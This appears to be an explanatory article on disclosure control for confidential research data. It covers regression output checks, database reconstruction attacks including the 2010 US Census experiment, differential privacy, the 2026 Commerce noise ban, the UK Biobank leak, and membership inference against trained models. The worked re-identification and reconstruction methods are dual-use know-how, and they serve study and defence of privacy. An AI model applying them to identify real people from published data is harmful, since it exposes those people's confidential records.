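Most regression coefficients are low risk because each one depends on every observation and on all the other variables in the model. If the economist estimates how machinery affects hiring while allowing for factory size and age, nobody can work out one factory's data from the coefficient. Subtracting the coefficients of two regressions does not reveal the data of a factory left out of one of them either, because removing it changes all the coefficients together.

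The exception is a regression that is really a table. In the six-row file, a regression of income on whether someone is a vet would give:

Income = £36,333 + £18,000 × (1 for a vet, 0 for a teacher)

The constant is the teachers' average, and adding the coefficient gives the vets' average, £54,333. Publishing the regression therefore releases both averages, which a careful checker would have refused. The same happens with more categories if the model includes every combination of them (called a saturated model). Adding a continuous variable such as age generally prevents this, because the coefficients no longer add up to simple group averages.

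Ritchie recommends checking whether a regression is saturated, in which case the checker should treat it as a table, and whether it has enough residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. Many facilities require at least ten residual degrees of freedom. If a regression of income has ten people and ten coefficients, it can fit the data perfectly, and anyone who knew a person's other characteristics could calculate that person's income exactly.

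He considers both problems very unlikely in real research, since a researcher would have to be "both extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to cause them. But when trainers put a saturated regression in an exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates missed it, so a human checker might well miss one in a real submission.

The U.S. Census Bureau checks the categories in every regression. If an economist reports a coefficient for whether a factory bought machinery, she must count the companies with and without new machines. If the outcome is also a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the factory hired anyone, she must count all four combinations. She does not have to count categories that she uses in the model but leaves out of the results. She must also check whether any numeric variable acts as a category in her sample. For example, the number of children in a family may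 run from 0 to 12 in the full data but only from 0 to 1 in a small sample, where it works like a yes-or-no variable.

Ordinary linear regressions on business data get a simpler concentration test if they include a continuous variable or if the researcher leaves out at least one coefficient. Either condition makes it harder to turn the results back into a table. The researcher then usually has to show only that no one or two companies supply too many of the observations, and doesn't have to test sales, payroll and every other amount in the model. Ritchie notes that British guidance once recommended hiding a coefficient as well, but he no longer thinks this is necessary.

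### Grouping statistics by shared risk

Researchers use too many statistical methods for facilities to write rules for each one. The SACRO project therefore sorted statistics into 14 groups by disclosure risk, called "statbarns" because farmers keep different animals in different barns. Averages and totals are in the same group because anyone who knows the number of people can convert one into the other. Medians are in a different group, although textbooks usually teach them alongside averages.

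The table covers the 12 groups that Ritchie had labelled safe or unsafe by October 2023.

| Group | Example | What could go wrong | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Count or percentage | Small groups, subtraction, or everyone sharing a trait | Unsafe |
| Linear aggregations | Average or total | Small groups, subtraction or dominance | Unsafe |
| Position | Median | A limit on the values of a small group | Unsafe |
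| End points | Maximum | Identifies one person or sets a limit for everyone | Unsafe |
| Calculated ratios | Odds ratio | Readers rebuild the table behind it | Unsafe |
| Survival tables | Patients still in treatment each day | Calendar dates help identify someone who left | Unsafe |
| Coefficients | Regression | A table in disguise, or too few observations | Safe |
| Hypothesis tests | t-test | Too few observations | Safe |
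| Shape | Standard deviation | A value of zero shows that everyone is the same | Safe |
| Mode | Most common eye colour | Everyone has the same value | Safe |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index of market power | One firm has nearly the whole market | Safe |
| Gini coefficient | Income inequality | Only two people in the data | Safe |

A type of output is "safe" if its formula makes disclosure very unlikely, however sensitive the data, though a checker may still confirm a simple condition such as a minimum number of observations. It is "unsafe" if a checker has to look at each result, and most unsafe results turn out to be harmless.

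The classification has to take account of what else a paper is likely to contain, as odds ratios show. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In Ritchie's example, 82 of 313 smokers have a disease, compared with seven of 632 non-smokers, which gives an odds ratio of 31.69. That number alone identifies nobody, but a paper would probably also report the size of each group and the total number of people with the disease, 89. Only one split of the 89 people fits all these numbers, so a reader could work out that seven non-smokers have the disease, a count that a minimum of ten would have hidden. The checker therefore needs to see the table behind the ratio.

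The grouping saves work because many common methods are in the safe groups. Regression coefficients and hypothesis tests alone account for about 70 percent of the roughly 110 statistics the project classified. The grouping also makes software such as ACRO easier to write, since it needs one set of checks for each group.

When Ritchie published the guide, he considered the "safe" label confirmed for only one of the six safe groups, regression coefficients, and provisional for the other five. The project had not yet analysed two of the 14 groups, linked tables and cluster analysis, so checkers were to treat both as unsafe.

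## How well does output checking protect people once many results are public?

Output checking works best against disclosures from a single result or an obvious pair of results, such as the two averages that revealed one person's income. It offers less protection as more results become public, because every accurate figure rules out some possible versions of the confidential records, and enough figures together may leave only one.

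### Rebuilding records from safe results

Suppose a data centre knows which of four people have diabetes, and it releases any count that covers at least three of them.

| Group | Number with diabetes |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cat | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dan | 2 |
| Ann, Cat, Dan | 1 |
| Ben, Cat, Dan | 1 |

Each count passes the threshold. But every person appears in three of the four groups, so the counts add up to three times the number of people with diabetes. The total is six, so two people have diabetes. Both are in the first group, which rules out Dan, and both are in the second, which rules out Cat, so they must be Ann and Ben.

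The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database from answers that contain small errors. They considered a database that records whether each of *n* people has a trait, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any group have it. If every answer is off by much less than √*n*, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can recover almost all the records.

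For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100. Suppose every answer is within five of the truth. The attacker looks for a list of yeses and noes that roughly fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about 2,000 people may fit some groups by luck, because wrong yeses cancel wrong noes. But in a random group, its count is typically off by about 22, so the attacker can soon reject it. The lists that remain are right about nearly everyone.

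Readers of research papers cannot choose the groups, so recovering records is much harder for them. But the proof means that neither a minimum group size nor light rounding can protect records against an unlimited number of accurate answers.

### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 309 million people, or nearly 490 per person. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the bureau uses. A team led by John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, tested whether someone could use these statistics to reconstruct individual people's records.

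The team treated each published count as an equation and used software to search for a set of records that satisfied all the equations. Each rebuilt record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but no name. The team compared these records with the confidential ones. To get names, it then searched commercial databases for people of the same sex and age on the same block, and checked the names against the census.

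| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt records that matched a real one on all five facts | 46% of the population |
| The same, allowing an error of one year in age | 71% |
| Records that seemed to match a named person in commercial data | 138 million people (45%) |
| Matches to a named person that were correct | 52 million people (17%) |

Abowd presented these results in 2019. They were alarming for the bureau but less useful to an attacker than they seemed, because 62 percent of the apparent matches were wrong and only someone with the confidential records could tell which. The bureau later estimated that an attacker with an accurate list of names, addresses and ages could correctly identify 179 million people, or 58 percent.

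Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the bureau's experiment had no control group. They generated random ages and sexes for imaginary blocks and found that just over half matched someone on the block. When they also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41 percent matched on all four characteristics, compared with the bureau's 46 percent. They concluded that guesswork could explain most of the bureau's success.

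Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, pointed out that many sets of records can fit the same tables, and each set may attach different facts to a given person. The bureau had found one set that fitted but had not shown that it was the only one.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) gave the bureau's fullest reply in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used 34 of the 180 sets of published tables and looked for blocks where only one set of records fit those tables. In one block of 16 people, for example, only one set of 16 records fit, so an attacker could be sure of the reconstruction without seeing any confidential data. They found that this was true of 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people.

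Abowd and colleagues also answered the argument about chance. An attacker who guesses the most common race on a block will be wrong about everyone of another race. In the perfectly rebuilt blocks, 3.4 million such people were also the only person of their age and sex on their block. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy.

*Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles, 2024) criticizes the bureau for switching from exact ages to age groups, which are easier to reconstruct. The reconstructed records also leave out how each person was related to the householder, which the census had asked. Finally, the bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables, so even a perfect reconstruction would recover the swapped data rather than people's original answers.

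The objections about scale are stronger than the objection about swapping. The 95 percent accuracy against the original answers implies that swapping protected few of the people most at risk. However, the 3.4 million people are about 1 percent of the population, and an attacker would already need to know their names, addresses, ages and sexes. The experiment showed that tables can expose individual records, but the harm it demonstrated was fairly limited.

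Research results also contain far fewer statistics per person than census tables. Even if Wyse and Meyer had published 1,000 estimates on Medicaid, they would have released only one for every 37,500 people in their data. The danger is greater when a project publishes many detailed tables about a few hundred people or firms.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy was a response to this problem of accumulation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It applies to the procedure that produces a result, not to the result itself. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. A procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results *S*:

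Probability that *M*(*D*) is in *S* ≤ e^ε × probability that *M*(*D′*) is in *S*

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely if ε is 0.1, and about 2.72 times as likely if ε is 1. This limits how much a reader can learn about that person's record from the result, whatever else the reader knows.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1 ÷ ε. The noise changes the count by about one on average when ε is 1, and by about ten when ε is 0.1.

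The ε values of separate results add up, so ten results at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1, which still offers some protection. A hundred have a combined ε of 10, which guarantees very little, because one person's data could then make a given set of results up to about 22,000 times as likely. An agency can therefore set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing results when it runs out. A minimum group size doesn't provide a running total like this.

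The guarantee does not prevent every unwelcome inference. If a study finds that smokers die younger, an insurer can apply the finding to a smoker who never took part. The definition also doesn't set a value for ε. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) quotes the bureau's promise that no one can re-identify a person "with any certainty". With a large enough ε, an attacker could still be fairly confident.

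### Why research centres mostly use thresholds and rounding

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, but research centres have mostly kept the older tests, partly because the noise that differential privacy adds distorts results from small samples the most. For example, 40 people might have an average income of $30,000. If the centre caps incomes at $200,000, changing one person's income could move the average by up to $5,000. With an ε of 1, the noise would also average $5,000 in either direction, which would make the figure nearly useless. For 4,000 people, it would average only $50.

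A privacy budget is harder to divide among research projects than among census tables, because a census office knows in advance which tables it will publish. An economist studying machinery chooses each regression after seeing the last one, and other researchers will want the same factory records years later. Someone would have to decide how much of the budget each project could use and what to do once it ran out.

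Noise also has to suit the statistical method, and researchers have to allow for it when they calculate the uncertainty of their estimates. When a research centre project needs noise, the U.S. Census Bureau designs a procedure for that case in consultation with disclosure avoidance officers. The Disclosure Review Board must then approve it, which can add substantially to the wait.

### Limits on how much researchers can release

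American centres instead try to limit the number of results. The U.S. Census Bureau warns that researchers cannot avoid the Board's attention by splitting a large request into several small ones, because the running count of estimates covers the whole project. The bureau also wants projects to release mainly regressions and other models, with only small tables to describe the samples.

This second rule may matter more than counting estimates. Four counts were enough to expose everyone in the diabetes example, while a thousand regression coefficients from millions of records might not expose anyone. The number of estimates is easy to track but measures risk only roughly, because it doesn't reflect how many people each estimate covers or how much the estimates overlap.

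Limits on individual projects also don't address the risk from combining results across projects. Two teams might each stay well within their limits while publishing results on overlapping groups. The first team to publish cannot check for implicit samples against a paper the other team hasn't written yet.

### The Commerce order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned noise infusion, the main alternative to these methods in official statistics, from all statistical products published by its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department of Commerce, 2026) defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries.

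They must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or reporting ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

The order does not list the banned techniques. At a statistics conference on 2 August, Census leaders said they read it as banning differential privacy, household swapping and most uses of synthetic data, according to Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* They still allow probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a number goes up or down. For example, a count of 7 might have a 60 percent chance of becoming 5 and a 40 percent chance of becoming 10, so the average result is still 7. However, the bureau will not use this method for the 2030 census, and using it in other products requires individual approval, according to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*.

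Before the order, the Census Bureau had decided to protect the 2030 population count of each block with noise that gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. Officials now have to redesign the tables used to draw voting districts. The last such tables without noise came from the 1980 census. Jarosz and colleagues report that those tables had less detail on race, left out the voting-age population and covered blocks only in some areas.

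### Arguments for and against the order

The order contains a policy but no explanation of what was wrong with noise. The Census Bureau later said that noise had led to concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and that accuracy was now the top priority. At the August conference, its leaders added that noise is hard to explain to the public and described the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy choice. Jarosz and colleagues say the officials supported these reasons with anecdotes but no solid research.

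Critics accept that a government may put accuracy first, but they see the choice of method as a technical question for the agencies' experts. APDU, an association of people who use public data, argues that banning noise will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. It adds that noise is often more accurate than rounding. The privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that agencies would still face the trade-off that noise was meant to manage.

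APDU's claim about accuracy is easy to check for a single count. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average, while differential privacy with an ε of 1 changes it by about one. But an agency that publishes billions of figures has to divide its ε among them, which makes each one noisier. Rounding to the nearest ten also never changes a count by more than five. The government can reasonably argue that rounding is easier to explain, but its case that rounding is always more accurate is weak.

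Small places stand to lose the most published data. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, according to APDU, so even county figures may be difficult to publish. Suppression can also remove harmless figures, as in the table of former students, where protecting two small counts could mean hiding two others. Agencies have long used coarsening, but PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* notes that they generally combined it with other methods rather than relying on it as the main protection.

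Some critics also suspect another motive. Jarosz and colleagues point to leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order as grounds for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the form.

The bureau's acting director, George Cook, told the conference that confidentiality law still forbids publishing information that would let someone identify people, including by reconstruction. The bureau therefore has to guard against the reconstruction attack it demonstrated, but can no longer use the method it had adopted to stop it.

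### Delays to the American Community Survey

The order soon disrupted the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of people and housing. On 4 August the bureau postponed the 2025 one-year estimates indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the commerce secretary in September that the order had directly caused the delay.

The bureau released the estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small numbers with those from the previous four years. It found no conclusive evidence that the bureau had published less.

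This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables. The five-year estimates cover places of every size and normally come out in December, but on 4 December 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. Four of the five years in that release will have the old protections. The full effect on small places will not appear until the estimates for 2025 to 2029, the first five-year estimates made entirely under the new policy.

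### Research papers and the order

The ban does not cover papers from the research data centres. Census leaders said so at the August conference, and the Census Bureau confirmed it in writing later that month. The bureau does not count an outside researcher's paper as something it disseminates, as long as the paper carries the usual disclaimer.

The centres' handbook dates from February 2026, four months before the order. It says that noise is "often required" for results about small places. Under the exemption, this requirement can remain in force. If the economist estimated the effect of machinery on hiring in one Ohio county, the Board could still ask her to add noise, although the bureau could not add noise to its own table for that county.

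The order does not mention research papers, so the exemption depends on how officials interpret "disseminated". They could narrow the exemption without changing the order. Without noise, the Board would have to refuse more local results or insist on larger areas.

The order may also bring the centres more work. Jarosz and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly need the confidential records as public data lose detail. Users worry about the cost and the difficulty for smaller institutions. More projects on the same records would also give an attacker more published results to combine.

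### How often does checking fail?

Evidence on this is scarce. No facility appears to publish how many disclosures have come from results it cleared, and nobody appears to have measured how often checkers approve real requests they should have refused. The nearest evidence is Ritchie's report that most trainee checkers missed a saturated regression in an exam. This suggests that people overlook rare problems, but it doesn't show how often those problems occur in real requests.

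The best-known privacy failures involved safeguards other than output checking, so they cannot show how reliable output checkers are. The Netflix Prize data were individual records, the 2010 census tables were official statistics, and the UK Biobank leak of 2026 involved a platform where nobody checked results.

Checked research is likely to lead to few disclosures, because most papers report averages and regressions for large groups, and few people have a motive to attack the results.

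A lack of reported disclosures is weak evidence that none have occurred. A rival who works out a firm's sales from a published total has no reason to tell anyone, and the firm may never find out. Data centre staff know what was released, but not what readers deduced from it. The risk can also grow after release. Census leaders acknowledged in August that AI tools are creating new ways to identify people, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

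Deliberate attacks on cleared results would provide better evidence than years without complaints. If testers attacked 300 randomly chosen requests and failed every time, they could be 95 percent confident that their methods would succeed against no more than about 1 percent of all requests. ONS handled about 2,000 requests a year in 2010, and at that rate up to about 20 releases a year could still be disclosive.

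## What did the UK Biobank leak of 2026 show about a platform without output checks?

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese online marketplace offered records about people in UK Biobank, a British charity that follows the health of half a million volunteers. The charity believes the records came from its online research platform. The charity approved the platform's users and kept the data on servers in Britain, much as a trusted research environment does, but nobody checked what researchers took out of the platform.

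Most public information about the leak comes from a report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. The charity's Oversight Committee wrote it, with help from an independent risk expert. Three of the committee's five members were trustees of the charity, so the investigation was largely internal.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions, gave samples and agreed to let researchers follow their health records. In 2012 the charity began sending approved researchers copies of the data, without names, to analyse on their own computers. Each institution signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the project ended, usually after three years.

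The charity built the platform in 2020 because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. The other data remained available for download until 2024.

| Period | Where researchers worked | What kept records from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2020 | Their own computers | The contract |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers or the platform | The contract, plus a technical block on downloading genome sequences |
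| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exceptions | A technical block on downloading any file the charity supplied; the contract and training for everything else |

Researchers still had to take their results off the platform to publish them. The contract and the charity's policy forbade them to include individual records, but no person or program checked whether they had.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until it had an output check. Hospital diagnoses and other health data remained available without one. The charity had decided to wait for an automated system because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It began looking for suppliers in February 2026. In March the campaign group medConfidential (2026) complained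 in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the charity claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

### Earlier exposures

The charity already faced concerns about who was obtaining its data. Rocher and Morley (2026) recalled in their editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. In 2025 intelligence officials expressed concern that one in five successful applications came from China.

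In March 2026, the Guardian reported that confidential UK Biobank data had repeatedly appeared online, according to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. Most of these exposures were accidental. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers posted participants' data with it. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, counted hundreds of public leaks in a year, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*.

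### The three listings

Rocher and Morley's editorial came out on 14 April 2026. The same day, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar studies. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records.

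UK Biobank traced the first listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account, taken data out and offered them for sale. UK Biobank traced the third listing to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher said much the same about a temporary employee.

The second listing is still unexplained. It included a screenshot with identifiers that the charity had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the dataset that the hospital's lead researcher obtained while looking into the listing was one the charity had supplied to a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai.

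The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could verify little of it independently. It did not know who stood to gain from the sales. The charity had only begun to review the platform's download logs, which go back to mid-2024. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential criticised the committee for publishing without an analysis of how many people had used the download function and what data they had downloaded. Without that analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether these were the only cases.

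### How the first accounts differed

Early accounts oversimplified the leak. Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO* (2026) described data "downloaded by three Chinese academic institutions", whereas the committee described individuals taking data out, two of them using other people's accounts. Ministers named three hospitals in parliament, but two were partners on the project behind the second listing, and Tongji Hospital was not among the three.

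The amount of data is also less certain than some reports implied. The science minister, Ian Murray (2026), told the House of Commons on 23 April about three listings. Reuters (2026) reported in *UK investigates after big health dataset listed for sale on China's Alibaba* that one dataset "appeared to contain" information on 500,000 people, but Civil Society repeated the claim without the word "appeared". According to the committee, the first seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants but supplied only screenshots showing some of them.

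UK Biobank told participants in its first message that it had been advised nobody had bought the data. The committee wrote only that it believed this. A contractor working for the charity obtained genuine records from the third listing, so at least one seller could supply real data.

### Which of the Five Safes failed?

UK Biobank said it had followed the Five Safes since it opened to researchers. Its project controls worked as designed. It reviewed each proposal, and the committee did not report that any of the projects behind the listings was bogus. But approving a project does little to control people outside it.

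The controls on people failed. The charity checked institutions' research records, ran background and sanctions checks on individuals, and required training, but two of the sellers avoided all of this by using a colleague's account. The charity had added a second login step, which protects against a stolen password but not against a colleague who lends out the account. An impostor at an American data centre would also have to get through a door that opens only with a government badge.

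The setting worked in part. The committee described the exported data as tables and did not report that anyone had taken out genome sequences, whose export the platform had always blocked. The company running the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Neither its alerts nor the charity's internet searches found the listings, and the charity learned of them from the anonymous email.

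The setting was formally safe, but not safe in practice, for copies that researchers had downloaded before the policy changed. About 1,200 projects still held such copies in April 2026. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data they no longer had the right to keep.

The data controls worked in one important respect, because researchers never had participants' names, addresses or NHS numbers to sell. The charity also leaves out rare occupations and blurs locations to a square kilometre, or to a ten-kilometre square where few people live. Whether this is enough is disputed. The committee knew of nobody in 14 years who had identified a participant without that person's cooperation, though such cases could easily go unreported. Rocher points to the Guardian's test, which picked out a participant in leaked data from two facts. That participant had cooperated, but a relative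 or colleague might know the same facts. The committee accepted that hard evidence on the risk was lacking and recommended commissioning some.

UK Biobank controlled outputs only through its contract, training and some written guidance, such as a rule against publishing very small counts. Under "safe outputs", the charity listed its review of researchers' publications. Such a review can catch a careless table in a journal, but not someone who sells records without publishing a paper. *Trust without safeguards*, a BMJ article, calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services because the others treat access to data and release of results as separate decisions.

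### Would an output check make a repeat impossible?

The committee wrote that once the charity had an output check, manual or automated, such an incident "should no longer be possible". This is close to right for large files, because a table with a row for each of 500,000 people looks nothing like a research result and even an inexperienced checker should stop it. A check would also catch many of the accidents with published code, if the researchers had worked on the platform.

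It would not affect the copies that researchers already hold. Researchers on the Second Xiangya Hospital project had downloaded data in earlier years, so someone there could have offered similar records without using the platform. The last of these older projects should end by April 2027, but the 700 unconfirmed deletions suggest that some copies will still exist after their contracts end.

An output check also doesn't stop people from using the borrowed accounts, so an unregistered person could still copy records from the screen. It is weak at catching values that someone has deliberately hidden. A letter in Nature, quoted in *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, argues that no platform of this kind can fully prevent misuse by authorised users.

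"Much harder" would therefore have been a better description than "no longer possible". A thief who had to get every file past a checker could probably take far fewer records, and each request would leave a trace. The difficulty would depend on how good the checker is. The charity plans to use AI for most decisions, so it would need to test how often the system passes files containing individual records, including files built to fool it.

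### The closure and the nine recommendations

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers. It first planned to reopen in early May with a strict limit on file sizes and daily monitoring of exports, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, but the committee decided the platform should stay shut until it had an output check.

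That check was one of nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank accepted:

- Tell a committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours.
- Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
- Commission an outside review of the charity's security.
- Review how researchers get access, how the charity monitors them and how it punishes misuse.
- Set up an in-house security team.
- Get researchers to delete downloaded data, and audit whether they have.
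- Stop individual records from leaving the platform, with a manual check first and an automated one later.
- Commission research on how easily someone could identify participants.
- Reconsider how much risk the board will accept.

The recommendation on contacting participants came from a failure unrelated to the platform. Emails went out over four days and letters took until 7 May, so many people heard about the leak from the news. The committee found that this angered them more than anything else. Even so, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people the charity could contact had confirmed their withdrawal from the study by 22 May.

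UK Biobank reported itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. Twelve days later, the regulator's criminal investigators opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party had broken the law. The regulator does not appear to have published findings from either inquiry by early December 2026.

### What the reopening allows

Collins (2026), the charity's chief executive, set out a three-stage return in *UKB-RAP: phased data access from September*. Researchers would first be able to analyse data but take nothing out. Later in 2026, they could take out a limited number of results after a manual check. An automated system would check all results by early 2027, although the committee's detailed timetable puts its completion between April and June.

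In the first stage, researchers can continue interrupted work, but their results must stay on the platform until there is someone to check them. This stage is therefore of limited use to researchers who need to publish. Only institutions that have completed their training, reports and deletions can return. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts and the bodies that supply health records must first be satisfied with the platform's security, and that UK Biobank will also restrict what researchers can upload.

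The platform was still closed at the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had approved the platform, but the charity was still waiting for the government and the health data bodies. By 26 November, a University of Manchester notice, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), described the dataset as "reopening" and invited researchers to a session on 16 December about what they could take off the platform.

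### The cost of closing and the cost of checking

The closure interrupted analyses and kept researchers out for at least six months. Researchers told UK Biobank about threatened thesis deadlines, missed conference submissions and delays to funded projects. UK Biobank waived storage charges and extended every project by six months, but the extension doesn't cover salaries that run out. It also closed pending applications, and applicants must apply again, according to *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (UK Biobank, 2026). It postponed new data until the first half of 2027, according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (UK Biobank, 2026).

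Much of this research is probably delayed rather than lost, though nobody has published an estimate. Closing the platform shut out the researchers who used the more controlled route, but it did not remove the older copies from researchers' own computers.

The charity estimated that checking every result by hand would take more than 80 staff, which would have been expensive. At 20 minutes per request, about the pace of ONS's checkers in 2010, 80 people working 1,600 hours a year could check 384,000 requests, or about 13 for every researcher the charity emailed. UK Biobank may need that much capacity, since a single genetic study can produce results for millions of variants. But it could have begun with a smaller team and a limit on how much each project took out, much as it now plans to do.

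## Can an AI model trained on confidential records be released safely?

A trained AI model may contain details of individual patients in a form that nobody can read, so a checker cannot recognise them as easily as in a file with one row per patient. Research environments can release some simple models with little risk. For a large model, tests can find leaks but cannot rule them out. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

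Researchers fit a model's weights to past cases so that it can make predictions about new ones. A hospital might use such a model to estimate which patients will need to come back, but only if the model can leave the environment where researchers built it.

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) was produced by GRAIMATTER, a project on how research environments should handle requests to release trained models. The team had earlier interviewed 14 British environments and six abroad, and found that none had a mature process for checking models. Even a simple model is usually too big to read through, and the team concluded that a person cannot tell by looking at a model whether it could reveal confidential data.

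### How a model can contain someone's record

Some methods store the training records in the model itself. Suppose a researcher uses the six-row file from the small town to build a nearest-neighbour model that predicts income from sex, year of birth and occupation. The model makes each prediction by looking up the most similar person in its training data, so the model file has to include all six rows. Anyone who opens the file can read that the female vet born in 1971 earns £61,000. DARE UK describes a similar model for predicting whether hospital patients would survive. Output checkers noticed that it contained patient records and refused to release it.

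A decision tree can reveal the vet's income even though it stores no rows. It sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are a vet, were born before 1980 and are female. Only one person in this file fits all three answers, so the tree's prediction for that branch is her exact income. A checker can treat each branch as a cell in a table and require at least ten people in it. This is harder with a random forest, which combines many trees that divide the same people in different ways.

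Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no branches to count. Each weight depends on many records, like a regression coefficient. Coefficients are usually low risk, but a regression becomes risky when it has as many coefficients as there are people in the data, and a large network can have far more weights than that. The network can then memorise records, which means that training leaves details of particular records in the weights. Rounding the weights gives little protection, because a model that still makes nearly the same predictions can reveal nearly the same information.

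A researcher could also deliberately hide records in a model. UK Biobank's tables total only about 20 gigabytes, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, so a model file of several gigabytes could hold a substantial part of them.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model whether a particular person was in its training data. DARE UK gives the example of a model that predicts the outcome of cancer treatment. Everyone in the training data had cancer, so anyone who can show that a politician was in the data learns that the politician had cancer.

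An attacker can sometimes work out whose records trained a model, because models often do better on the cases used to train them. Suppose a model is right about 99 percent of its training patients and 80 percent of new ones. An attacker has a list of patients, half from each group, and knows the true answers. If the attacker guesses that the patients the model gets right were in the training data and the rest were not, the guess will be correct for 99 percent of the training patients and 20 percent of the others. That is 59.5 percent overall, compared with 50 percent from tossing a coin. More careful attacks do better. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that hospital models are especially exposed, because they often learn from small groups of patients and memorise more as a result.

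A related attack infers an unknown fact about someone. In another of DARE UK's examples, the attacker knows that a member of parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker queries the model with many versions of this description and finds that the MP is very probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that successful membership inference does not by itself show harm, because the attacker must already know something about the person and may learn only where the person was treated. Under the paper's test, a model fails if the details that revealed someone's membership also identify that person uniquely. This test is sensible for a model trained on a whole population, but less reassuring for one trained on cancer patients or drug users, because membership alone would reveal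 their diagnosis or drug use.

### What recent studies measured

*PSyGenTAB* (2026) tested a program that generates artificial patient records from real ones. On a set of diabetes data, an existing generator without privacy constraints scored 0.51 for how well an attacker could distinguish people in the training data from people outside it, which is statistically no better than guessing. The new generator, which has privacy constraints, scored 0.56. The paper says the constraints may slightly strengthen protection, but 0.56 is slightly worse than 0.51. Both scores are low, but they apply to artificial records, and someone who holds a model's weights has more information to use in an attack.

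An average can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose an attack identifies ten of 1,000 training patients with certainty and is pure guesswork for the other 990. A common score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training patient above a random outsider:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

This model looks safe on average, although ten people have lost their privacy completely. A checker would examine every cell in a table rather than the average.

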